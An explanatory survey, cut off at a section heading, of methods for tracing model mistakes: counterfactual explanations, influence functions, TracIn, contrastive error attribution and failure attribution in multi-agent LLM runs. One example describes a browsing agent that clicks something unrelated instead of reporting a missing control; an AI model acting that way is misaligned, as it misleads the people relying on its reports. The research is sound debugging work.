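Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021) designed the method in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* specifically to explain errors. It changes concepts that people have names for, such as snow, stripes or blur. To represent a concept, they usually collect 100 images that show it and 100 that don't, and find the direction in the network's internal representation that best separates the two groups.

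Given a misclassified image, the method searches for the amount w_i of each concept to add or remove. If h is the image's internal representation and c_i the direction for concept i, it minimises

L(h + Σ w_i c_i) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂,

where L is the loss on the expected output, which builds the right answer into the search. The other terms favour explanations with few concepts. The method can't add a concept that the image already shows, remove one it lacks, or add more of it than the strongest example contains. For a zebra that a network labelled "African hunting dog", a high positive score for stripes means that more stripes would have made "zebra" more probable.

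The researchers tested the method on 20 networks with known faults. They trained each network to recognise five kinds of animal, with a misleading concept planted in its training images. For example, one network saw dogs only in snow. It recognised 76% of dogs in snow but 12% of other dogs. For each network, the researchers took 50 misclassified images that showed the affected animal without the planted concept. They then checked whether the method ranked that concept among its top three.

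The method ranked the planted concept in its top three for 95% of the images on average, compared with 73% for CoCoX, an earlier method that the researchers had to reimplement, and 2% for random choice. A simpler version that tested one concept at a time reached 91%, so searching over all the concepts together added only a little. When the researchers applied the full method to a network without a planted pattern, the concept appeared in the top three only 4% of the time. This is strong evidence that the method can detect a simple bias. However, the result varied between networks and was only 70% for the one trained on images of dogs only on grass.

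The explanation for the dogs without snow is that adding snow would correct the prediction. This is useful to an engineer, though not to a photographer, because the engineer can look for photos of dogs without snow to add to the training data.

The method can only name concepts in its library. When the researchers removed "snow" from the library, the top five suggestions for the same errors were "mountain", "car", "dog", "minibike" and "headlight". They describe such suggestions as hints, but most of these would be hard to interpret without knowing that the answer was "snow".

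They also tried the method on medical images, using a skin-disease classifier trained on 259 images of allergic contact dermatitis on the lightest skin and 24 on dark skin. In 23 of 24 errors on images of this condition on dark skin, "dark skin type" was among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. The researchers had added this concept to the library themselves. For some skin photographs, the method also suggested "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues say users can easily discard such suggestions, but users who keep only the sensible ones are selecting explanations by plausibility.

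### Changes too small to see

The main objection to counterfactual explanations is that a change can restore the right answer without being meaningful. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a different output. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a method for creating them, looks for the smallest change that alters an image's classification, which they call a counterfactual by a different name.

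Suppose the husky classifier also received 10,000 pixels. Each pixel's weight differs by only 0.01 between "wolf" and "husky", in either direction, and the pixels' effects cancel out for this photograph. Changing every pixel by 0.006 in the direction that favors "husky" would shift the gap by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 = 0.6. That is enough to produce "husky", even though the snow value is still 1 and the photograph looks the same.

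This explanation is faithful, since the classifier would output "husky" for the changed image. But it shows only how fragile the prediction is, and a similar change could produce another wrong answer. If the pixel weights for "wolf" and "cat" differed by as much, but in an unrelated pattern, changing each pixel by 0.026 would produce "cat". Running the same search with a deliberately wrong target can test for this problem. If a similarly tiny change produces that target, the change that produced the right answer is little evidence of what caused the error.

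### Keeping the changes realistic

One reply is to prefer counterfactuals that change only a few features, since adversarial methods mostly make small changes to many. This works better for a loan application than for a photograph, where changing a few pixels can still be meaningless. Wachter and colleagues themselves thought counterfactuals for images wouldn't be reliable until researchers could better describe what real images are like.

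Some methods use generative models to keep the changes realistic. Dhurandhar and colleagues use an autoencoder to penalise unrealistic changes, but they left it out for brain scans because they had too few scans to train it. Another method, Revise, searches through the compressed codes of a generative model and turns each code back into an image. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a test in which Revise found no answer for 22% of handwritten digits. The reconstructed image can also differ from the original in ways unrelated to the error.

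Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, avoid scattering changes across the whole image by changing only a chosen region. A generative model fills in that region, guided by the classifier. Someone who suspected that the snow caused the error could mark the ground around the husky and see whether a new background produced the right answer. The method can't reveal a cause outside the marked region, so it is more useful for testing a suspected cause than for finding one.

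Concepts and swapped image parts also make explanations easier to understand, but they require a concept library or a suitable second photograph. All these restrictions can also hide the real cause of an error. If faint camera noise caused the error, a method that allows only natural-looking changes would have to correct the output in some other way, and its explanation would look more sensible but omit the noise.

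### How people correct the same images

Delaney and colleagues compared counterfactuals from four methods with ones that people drew. A network with 98.9% accuracy had misclassified 107 images of handwritten digits, and the researchers chose 50 of these at random. They told 42 computer science students the network's answer and the correct one for each image. The students edited the images with a digital pen and eraser to help the network label them correctly. The researchers told half of the students to make the smallest possible changes.

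The students, even those asked for the smallest changes, made larger changes than three of the methods, including the one by Wachter and colleagues and the pertinent negatives. The fourth method, Revise, changed the images about as much as the students did, or more, depending on the measure of distance.

The network gave the correct digit an average probability of 0.94 after the students' edits, compared with 0.66 for the best of the four methods. This difference is partly due to the methods' design, because a search for the smallest change tends to stop soon after the prediction changes. Delaney and colleagues conclude that people's counterfactuals are more typical of the correct class, but their measurements are mixed. In one test, a simple classifier trained on the edited images scored 50.05 with the students' edits and 49.25 with the best method's. On a measure of how well an edited image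 fits in with its nearest neighbours in the data, Revise scored 0.32 and the students 0.06.

The comparison also used the average of all the students' edits to each image. Averaging smooths out individual quirks, so the human versions may have looked more typical than any one student's drawing.

In a pilot study with 30 misclassified doodles, five people did the same task. They added rotor blades to a helicopter that the network had labelled "mushroom", while the methods changed a few pixels or, in the case of Revise, found no answer. The participants knew only the network's answer, not how it had reached it, so they drew what they thought a helicopter needed. Turning a poor drawing into a clear one can correct many possible causes of an error at once, without showing which of them misled the network. Most people would probably still find the rotor blades a better explanation than the methods'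 changes.

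## Tracing a wrong output to training examples

Adding rotor blades to a drawing of a helicopter can correct one prediction, but it doesn't show why the network learned to make the mistake. Researchers use data attribution to look for the reason in the training examples. If they know the expected output, they can ask which examples made the model prefer the wrong one.

The direct way to test whether a training example caused a wrong output is to remove it, retrain the model and see whether the error goes away. Testing 50,000 examples this way would take 50,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effect instead.

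### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated this effect with a technique from statistics. Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise R. The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Give one training example z a little extra weight, ε. The new weights minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ).
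2. At a minimum the gradient is zero. If the weights have moved by Δ, then ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small move, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is about ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives showing how the gradient changes as the weights move. ∇R(θ̂) is zero because training had already reached a minimum, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
4. The loss on a test case therefore changes by about ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · Δ = −ε∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

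Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, which changes the test loss by about

(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂) · H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

If this number is negative, removing the example would lower the test loss, so the example was harmful.

The fourth step uses the expected output, because a test case consists of an input and an output. If z_test is the photograph of the husky with the label "husky", the harmful examples are those that made the right answer less probable. The label can also be the model's own answer, "wolf". *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the model's own answer for text classifiers, so a high score there means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

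The two versions can also be combined by subtracting one influence score from the other. In the running example, the loss is 1.02 for "husky" and 0.52 for "wolf". The difference, 0.5, equals the gap between the two logits because the total that softmax divides by cancels out. The combined score therefore measures how a training example affected this gap, which contrastive attribution explains with input features.

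Koh and Liang checked their estimates on a test image that a simple digit classifier got wrong. They removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn, retrained the classifier, and found that the loss on the test image changed by almost exactly the predicted amount. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 for a small neural network that violated the assumption in the third step because it hadn't finished training.

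Koh and Liang also traced an error they had deliberately caused. They took data on about 20,000 diabetic patients and deleted 20 of the 24 children under ten, leaving four, three of whom had returned to hospital within 30 days. A model trained on this data to predict who would return misclassified many children. The cause wasn't obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one marking children. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

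### Following the training steps

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so a model with a million weights has a trillion entries in its Hessian. Koh and Liang approximate the products they need without storing the Hessian, but this is still slow and complicated. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which needs no second derivatives.

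Suppose that training uses example z for one step of size η. The weights move by −η∇L(z), so the loss on the test case falls by about η∇L(z_test) · ∇L(z). TracIn adds up these reductions over all the steps that used z. Nobody stores the weights after every step, so the practical version uses a few saved copies, called checkpoints:

TracIn(z, z_test) = Σ_i η_i ∇L(z, θ_i) · ∇L(z_test, θ_i).

Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores "proponents" and those with negative scores "opponents". The examples suspected of causing the error are the opponents when z_test has the expected output and the proponents when it has the wrong output.

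TracIn and influence functions can score repeated data differently. If two nearly identical articles contain the same false claim, removing one changes little, so an influence function can give both a low score. TracIn credits each article for the training steps that used it.

To test TracIn, the researchers changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to plausible wrong ones. They then scored each photograph's influence on its own loss. A mislabelled photograph tends to score high because the rest of the data does little to reduce its loss. The top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. The test shows that TracIn can find bad labels, which is easier than finding the labels responsible for one particular error.

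### Subtracting the score for the corrected text

For generated text, a high score may only mean that a training example is about the same subject. Suppose a language model writes that the Aldermoor bridge opened in 1931, when the right year is 1913. To keep the arithmetic small, let the model have two weights. The first makes it more likely to write about the bridge's opening, and the second shifts the year between 1913 and 1931. The gradient of the loss is (2, 1) for the wrong sentence and (2, -1) for the corrected one. With one checkpoint and a step size of 1, three training texts get these TracIn scores:

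| Training text | Gradient | Score for "1931" | Score for "1913" | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A long history of the bridge that omits the year | (3, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| A news item with the false year | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A guidebook with the right year | (1, -2) | 0 | 4 | -4 |

The ordinary score for the wrong sentence ranks the long history first, although the history supports both years equally. The difference ranks the news item first.

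Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, turned this subtraction into a method for finding faulty training data. They point out that making a wrong text less probable doesn't ensure that the model produces the right one, because the model could write many other things instead. As with input features, the subtraction matters much less in a classifier with two classes.

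Their method works as follows:

1. Collect a few wrong outputs and have a person correct each one with as few edits as possible.
2. Make two copies of the model. Train one for a few steps on the corrected texts and the other for a few steps on the wrong texts.
3. Compute the loss of every training example under both copies. The example's score is its loss under the copy trained on the corrections minus its loss under the copy trained on the errors.
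4. Train a separate classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, then use it to rank the whole training set.

An example gets a high score if learning the correction makes that example less probable. After one training step of size η, the weights of the two copies differ by η∇[L(wrong) − L(corrected)], so the score of example z is about

η∇L(z) · ∇[L(wrong) − L(corrected)].

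This is the last column of the bridge table. Taking real training steps avoids the approximation. It also uses less compute, because the method needs only the loss of each training example, not its gradient. The classifier in the fourth step smooths out noisy individual scores and can find more errors of the same kind.

### Finding planted errors

Ladhak and colleagues planted errors in XSum, a collection of news articles with short summaries. For instance, when an article and its summary both mentioned England, half the time they changed "England" to "China" in the summary. They did the same with three other pairs of places and trained BART, a language model, on the result. For each pair, they took five summaries in which the model had made the planted mistake and restored the original place name to get the corrections.

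The table shows how well each method ranked the planted examples. A score of 100 would mean that all the planted examples came first, while a random ranking averages 0.8. BM25 is a standard search method that only matches words.

| Planted change | Share of training data | BM25 | TracIn | Contrastive error attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| England to China | 1.2% | 31.7 | 5.7 | 94.1 |
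| Wales to Scotland | 0.9% | 7.7 | 2.7 | 90.3 |
| Australia to France | 0.4% | 9.6 | 2.4 | 91.7 |
| London to Belfast | 0.6% | 2.7 | 2.1 | 96.4 |

The researchers then tested their method with parts removed, using the London and Belfast errors. Without the final classifier, the score fell from 96.4 to 86.5. When they also removed the contrast with the corrected text, leaving only the wrong summaries, it fell to 17.7. Adding the contrast and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2.1 to 86.8. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the corrected text, and the choice between real training steps and gradient products matters less.

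The test was easy in one respect, because the corrections exactly reversed the change that the researchers had made to the training data, so the two texts differed only in the planted fault. An editor correcting a real error has to guess which change will isolate the cause.

### Removing the flagged data and retraining

Ladhak and colleagues also looked for real errors in a summarisation model trained on *New York Times* articles. About 18% of its summaries named a person who wasn't in the article. They corrected 20 such summaries by hand, used each method to choose training examples to remove, and trained new models on the rest. These are the percentages of summaries that still named an absent person:

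| Method | After removing 20,000 examples | After removing 50,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| BARTScore (compares internal representations) | 15.0 | 14.3 |
| TracIn | 17.2 | 17.9 |
| Contrastive error attribution | 11.9 | 5.2 |

The last figure is a reduction of about 70%. For comparison, the researchers used name-recognition software to remove every training summary that named a person absent from its source text. This removed about 23,000 summaries and reduced the rate to 7.1%. Contrastive error attribution achieved a lower rate only after removing twice as many examples, so it must have discarded many summaries that the software had not flagged. The new summaries also overlapped slightly less with the reference summaries, scoring 42.5 instead of 44.5 on a standard measure.

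Many of the faulty training summaries began with the name of a reviewer or columnist that didn't appear in the article's text. These names were presumably accurate, but the model couldn't have worked them out, so it learned to guess. For example, it credited a review by Peter Marks to Ben Brantley. After the cleaning, the new model described the review without naming anyone, which is an improvement, but it still couldn't supply the right name.

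A third experiment used E2E, a dataset for turning lists of facts about restaurants into descriptions. Using five corrected errors, contrastive error attribution reduced the model's rate of factual errors from 6.1% to 2.8%, while TracIn reduced it to 5.1%. Rules that other researchers had written after studying hundreds of examples reduced it to 1.4%. Contrastive error attribution and TracIn were closer at ranking the faulty training examples, scoring 71.6 and 65.8, compared with 50.5 for a random order.

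### The smallest change that flips the prediction

One can search for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a prediction, instead of scoring every example. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, do this for binary text classifiers, where changing a wrong prediction always corrects it. They use influence functions to estimate how much removing each example would change the predicted probability. They then add examples to the set, starting with the one whose removal would help most, until the estimated total change is enough to flip the prediction. An improved version repeats the search within this set to shrink it.

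The success rate depended on the task. For film reviews, using words as features, the method found a set of training examples for 78% of test cases, and retraining without those examples flipped essentially all of these predictions. For graded essays, it found a set only 12% of the time. For tweets represented by a neural network's features, it found a set in 90% of cases, but retraining flipped the prediction in only 68%. The film review sets contained 151 examples on average, though many were much smaller.

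In one case, the classifier labelled a positive review negative, apparently because the review mentioned a "sex drugs and show tunes plot". Removing a single training review, which complained of a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have corrected the prediction, but that review was correctly labelled negative. Finding a small set of examples whose removal flips a prediction shows that the prediction depended on them, not that anything is wrong with them. Several different sets may also flip the same prediction.

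Another option is to relabel training examples. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) report in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* that changing fewer than 2% of the training labels could always flip a prediction. Their result covers two-class models whose loss has a single minimum, which excludes deep networks. With more than two classes, the new prediction would also have to match the expected output, as in a counterfactual search.

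### How far to trust the scores

Deep networks violate the assumptions behind influence functions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. The estimates also depended on training settings and the choice of test case. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues responded in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023) by examining how researchers validate these estimates. It is reasonable to question the validation, because removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect that random variation between training runs can easily hide. Removing a whole group of suspect examples and retraining, as Ladhak and colleagues did, gives a clearer result.

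TracIn has a different weakness. Its derivation assumes simple training on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. Pruthi and colleagues extended the formula to batches of examples, but *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) warns that such methods still go wrong when the formula doesn't match the optimiser, batches or step-size schedule used in training.

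Influence functions require so much computation that they are hard to use on the largest models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes abandoning them for this reason and instead retrieving training passages that resemble the output. The paper states that this doesn't measure what caused the output. In the bridge example, such a search could easily return the long history.

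Missing data is a more basic problem, because scoring the training set cannot identify an example that was never in it. Pruthi and colleagues show a photograph of a microphone that a network labelled "band-aid". The training images that did most to move the network towards the right answer showed microphones of a different style, so the researchers suggest adding more images like the misclassified one. TracIn can help to choose them, because its formula can also estimate how much training on a new example would have reduced the loss on the expected output.

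### Large language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now test these methods on language models with billions of weights, still mostly by planting the cause of the error in the training data. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) changed names in training texts, such as "Microsoft" to "Google", and tried to trace the resulting false facts back to those texts. Methods based on gradients usually beat BM25, but on the largest model, the best of them and a simple comparison of internal representations each ranked about 63% of the relevant texts in the top 50. No method was best on every task. When the researchers looked for unsafe training examples, many methods also flagged safe refusals written in a similar style.

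Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why such methods fail. They taught a model invented facts and checked whether each method could find the documents that stated them. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK, a gradient method, recovered fell from about 90% to below 10%. This happened partly because the ordinary loss has almost no gradient for a token that the model already predicts confidently, even if that token states the fact. The researchers therefore replaced −ln p, where p is the token's probability, with −ln[p/(1 − p)]. This makes the gradient 1/(1 − p) times as large, or 100 times as large when p is 0.99. They also counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, so that the rest of the text couldn't outweigh them.

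In one test with misleading lookalike documents, a simple gradient product recovered 1% of the right documents. Two changes focus the score on the few words that matter. Changing the loss raised recovery to 35%, counting only the top ten tokens raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The new loss compares a token with all its alternatives together, whereas Ladhak and colleagues compare an error with one correction.

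Other recent methods start from the wrong output alone. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares training examples with a bad answer using the model's internal values at the end of the prompt and the gradient at the start of the answer. When harmful examples were planted in the training data of Llama 2, they made up 99.6% of the 100 examples the method ranked highest, compared with 42.5% for the best alternative. But the harmful examples may have been unusually easy to find because they differed so much from the ordinary instructions around them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) briefly trains a model towards a generated text and away from it, then measures how the loss on the training data changes. This closely resembles contrastive error attribution, except that training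 a model away from an error is not the same as training it towards the correction.

The expected output can also help after suspect training examples have been found. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four language models decline questions that have no known answer. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning examples, then compared deleting them, doubling their weight and rewriting their answers. Deleting or reweighting them had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting their answers as refusals raised the models' refusal rate, and raised it more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. Influence scores may therefore help identify examples worth rewriting to teach the expected output, even when deleting those examples wouldn't correct the error.

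Anyone who uses one of these rankings as evidence should check it with a second kind of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could report only the methods that support their claim about the data.

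## Explaining mistakes in generated text

Contrastive error attribution finds the training examples behind a mistake by comparing the whole wrong text with a corrected version. Explaining the same mistake in terms of the prompt requires choosing a single position in the text, because a language model computes new logits for every token. One has to find where the text first goes wrong and compare the token the model chose there with one that would have continued the text correctly.

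Suppose someone asks a language model when a train will arrive if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. The model writes, "85 minutes is 1 hour and 15 minutes, so the train arrives at 10:55." The right answer is 11:05. The first mistake is "15", the error token, which should have been "25", the contrast token. Comparing "10:55" with "11:05" instead would mostly explain a correct calculation, since 10:55 is 1 hour and 15 minutes after 9:40.

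Comparing the final answers has some use, because the explanation would probably highlight the "15", and one could then ask about it. In an answer with hundreds of steps, though, one would have to work backwards through every step affected by the mistake.

### The earliest decisive error

Most research on finding the first mistake concerns agents, systems in which a language model works on a task over many steps, for example by searching the web, opening files and running code. In a multi-agent system, several agents with different roles work together. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the mistake to look for. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace the mistaken action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it and let the later steps change accordingly. If the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds,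 the mistake at step t was decisive. A run can contain several decisive errors, so they attribute the failure to the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

The train answer has two decisive errors. Changing "15" to "25" would correct the answer if the model then added the times properly, and changing "10:55" to "11:05" would correct it directly. The rule picks "15" because that error comes first.

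The definition is somewhat unclear about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early mistake decisive, because everything after it would be right. If the same agent instead continues from the corrected step, it may make another fatal mistake. A run with two independent fatal mistakes might then have no decisive error, because correcting either would leave the other.

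### Asking a language model to find the error

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. The tasks were questions that require research, such as browsing websites and reading files. An algorithm generated most of the systems, and their runs lasted at most 10 steps. The other failures came from Magentic-One, a system designed by people, whose runs lasted up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

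The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and tried three ways of finding the decisive step, each with and without the right answer to the original question. GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of logs in which GPT-4o named the exact step.

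| Method | Generated systems, answer given | Generated systems, no answer | Magentic-One, answer given | Magentic-One, no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole log at once | 12.5 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 25.5 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 24.0 | 16.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Random guessing | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The best method averaged 14.2% across the four conditions. Zhang and colleagues report that knowing the right answer helped in every comparison, but their figures for the exact step show an improvement in only three of six. On Magentic-One, the differences amount to about one run each. Knowing the answer mattered more for the generated systems, where two methods beat random guessing with the answer and none did without it.

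Naming the responsible agent was easier. GPT-4o was right 53.5% of the time on average when it read the whole log at once, and every method did better when given the correct answer. This pattern is plausible because a final answer shows that a run failed but not where. Someone who knows that the train arrives at 11:05 still has to check the conversion from minutes to hours.

Accuracy fell as logs got longer and was close to zero for runs of more than 90 steps. Combining two methods, so that GPT-4o first chose an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, raised accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3%, but this was the most expensive method. Some of the difficulty came from the prompt. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, numbered the steps and added a reminder of the experts' labelling guidelines. These changes raised GPT-4o's accuracy on Magentic-One from 6% to 24% when it was given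 the right answer and the whole log in one prompt.

### Doubtful labels and inherited mistakes

The labels are another difficulty. The three experts spent about 84 hours on them, were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and settled disagreements by discussion. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One failures and found the labels for 14 uncertain. GPT-5 named the labelled step in 7% of the uncertain cases and 53% of the other 15, while GPT-4o did so in 24% and 44%. If the reviewers noticed some doubtful labels because the models' answers differed from them, these gaps are too large, but the reviewers' reasons for doubting the labels are convincing.

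In nine of the 14 uncertain cases, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. During one run, for example, the agent in charge told the web-browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven cases, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. (Some cases had more than one of these problems.)

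Later steps can also look worse than the decisive one. *10:55* contradicts the right answer directly, while *15* is wrong only on closer inspection. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls this "downstream contamination" and proposes using a language model's attention patterns to pass suspicion back to earlier steps. *DeFA* (2026) has a language model trace how mistakes spread between steps. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another compared two rankings at step 16, and the system output the resulting count at step 19. DeFA blamed step 16, which matches the dataset's label. But the language model only judged whether correcting that step would have saved the run, and nobody reran it with the correction.

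When a model reads an agent's log to find a mistake, its internal values may contain more information about the mistake than its written answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) trained simple linear classifiers on these values. For a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, the classifiers found the right step in 47.6% of one set of runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that such values separate the decisive step from other steps only to a limited extent, and trained a second network to transform them. The two results are compatible, because a trained classifier can use a small difference that is hard to see in the raw values. But these values belong to the model reading the log, so they don't show why the agent made its mistake.

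### Replaying a run with one step changed

Ma and colleagues run the experiment that the definition of a decisive error describes. They save the system's state at every step. A language model then divides a failed run into its separate attempts, suggests which step in each was faulty, and rewrites the plan or an instruction at that step. The system resumes from there with everything before it unchanged. The researchers replay each edit three times because the outcome can vary.

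They count the suggested cause as confirmed if at least two of the three replays succeed. If fewer succeed but the system follows the edit in at least two replays, the result depends on progress. The suggestion is partly confirmed if those replays got noticeably closer to the answer and refuted if they didn't. Everything else is inconclusive. Here are the results for three sets of questions, in per cent:

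| Questions | Edits tested | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| GAIA, mixed difficulty | 99 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |

In one refuted case, the suggested fault was that the browsing agent couldn't find a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the agent was instructed to jump to the end of an article, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down one page. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits of this kind solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

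Between 17.6% and 27.5% of the replays on these questions succeeded, as did 49% of those on a set of mathematics problems with a different system. Asking the system to criticise and revise its finished answer fixed none of the 26 failed runs in the mixed GAIA set. This comparison favours editing a run in the middle over revising it at the end, but a language model that samples its tokens might have succeeded on a second attempt without any edit. Replaying from the same point with the original instruction would show how often that happens. An edit can also help by making an instruction clearer, even if the suggested fault was harmless.

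*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for chance by resampling the suspect step many times from the same model and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its validation used artificial examples with a known cause. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) changes the input at the suspect step and sets a low temperature to keep the rest of the run fairly stable while still letting the agent adapt.

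Even an unedited replay can differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an environment where tool calls sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of the language model. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. The differences arose because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. When that position was also restored, all the differences disappeared.

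All these cases had the same final outcome, so checking only whether the task succeeded would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences change what a language model does. They argue that anyone who blames a failure on an earlier step should report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. They found no method for agents that does this.

Who&When Pro is a newer dataset with 12,326 labels. Its creators replayed the start of each run and inserted one error, so the cause of the failure is known in advance. This avoids most disputes over labels, although inserted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

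### Choosing the two tokens

Replaying a run can confirm which step was decisive, but it doesn't explain why the model took that step. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applies the idea of an earliest error to single tokens and then examines the model's computation. The researchers collected failures on four standard benchmarks, using Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion weights) for three and Qwen3-4B for the agent tasks in GAIA2. The models always chose the most probable token.

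| Benchmark | Tasks | Failures | Average prompt length (tokens) | Failures with a usable pair of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long agent tasks | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

They selected the tokens as follows:

1. Four large language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) each read the failed answer and name the first token that departs from a correct one.
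2. If at least two of them agree, people check the choice and correct it if necessary.
3. The researchers look through the failing model's ten most probable tokens at that position. The contrast token is the highest-ranked one that leads back to a correct answer.
4. If none does, they look at the ten most probable tokens of a larger model from the same family, and if that fails, a person supplies a token.
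5. They discard the pair unless the error token's logit is more than 1 above the contrast token's, which makes the error token at least 2.7 times as probable.

The fifth step guards against rounding error. Storing a model's numbers less precisely can shift a logit difference by about 0.5, so the husky classifier's gap of 0.5 would have been too small to distinguish from rounding error.

At least two of the four models identified exactly the same error token in 74% of the IFEval failures, 57% of those in EvalPlus and 56% in MATH. Allowing a difference of three tokens raised agreement to between 87% and 89%. People approved between 79% and 96% of the exact matches, depending on the benchmark. These figures are far above chance, but three tokens is a wide tolerance when the logit difference comes from one position. In the train answer, the token three places before "15" is the "1" of "1 hour",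 which is correct. Human checking is therefore an important part of the procedure.

The rule for contrast tokens has the largest effect on which failures remain. According to the paper's main text, replacing the error token with the contrast token must actually correct the model's continuation. The comparison would then be a small experiment that reruns the model with only one token changed. The appendix only requires that the contrast token would "plausibly" lead to a more correct continuation. It is unclear how many pairs passed only this weaker test.

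The researchers couldn't find a suitable contrast token for 67.3% of the IFEval failures and 68% of the GAIA2 failures. For programming, the larger obstacle was finding the error token, which they couldn't do in 43.3% of failures. They kept a failure only if changing a single token let the model finish the task, which favours failures that were close to success and excludes problems that Qwen3-0.6B didn't know how to solve at all. The findings therefore describe between a sixth and two fifths of the failures on each benchmark, and these are probably not typical.

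The number of usable failures is uncertain. The percentages imply about 145 on the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, but the appendix gives the total as 57 and doesn't explain the difference.

### Passing the logit difference back through the model

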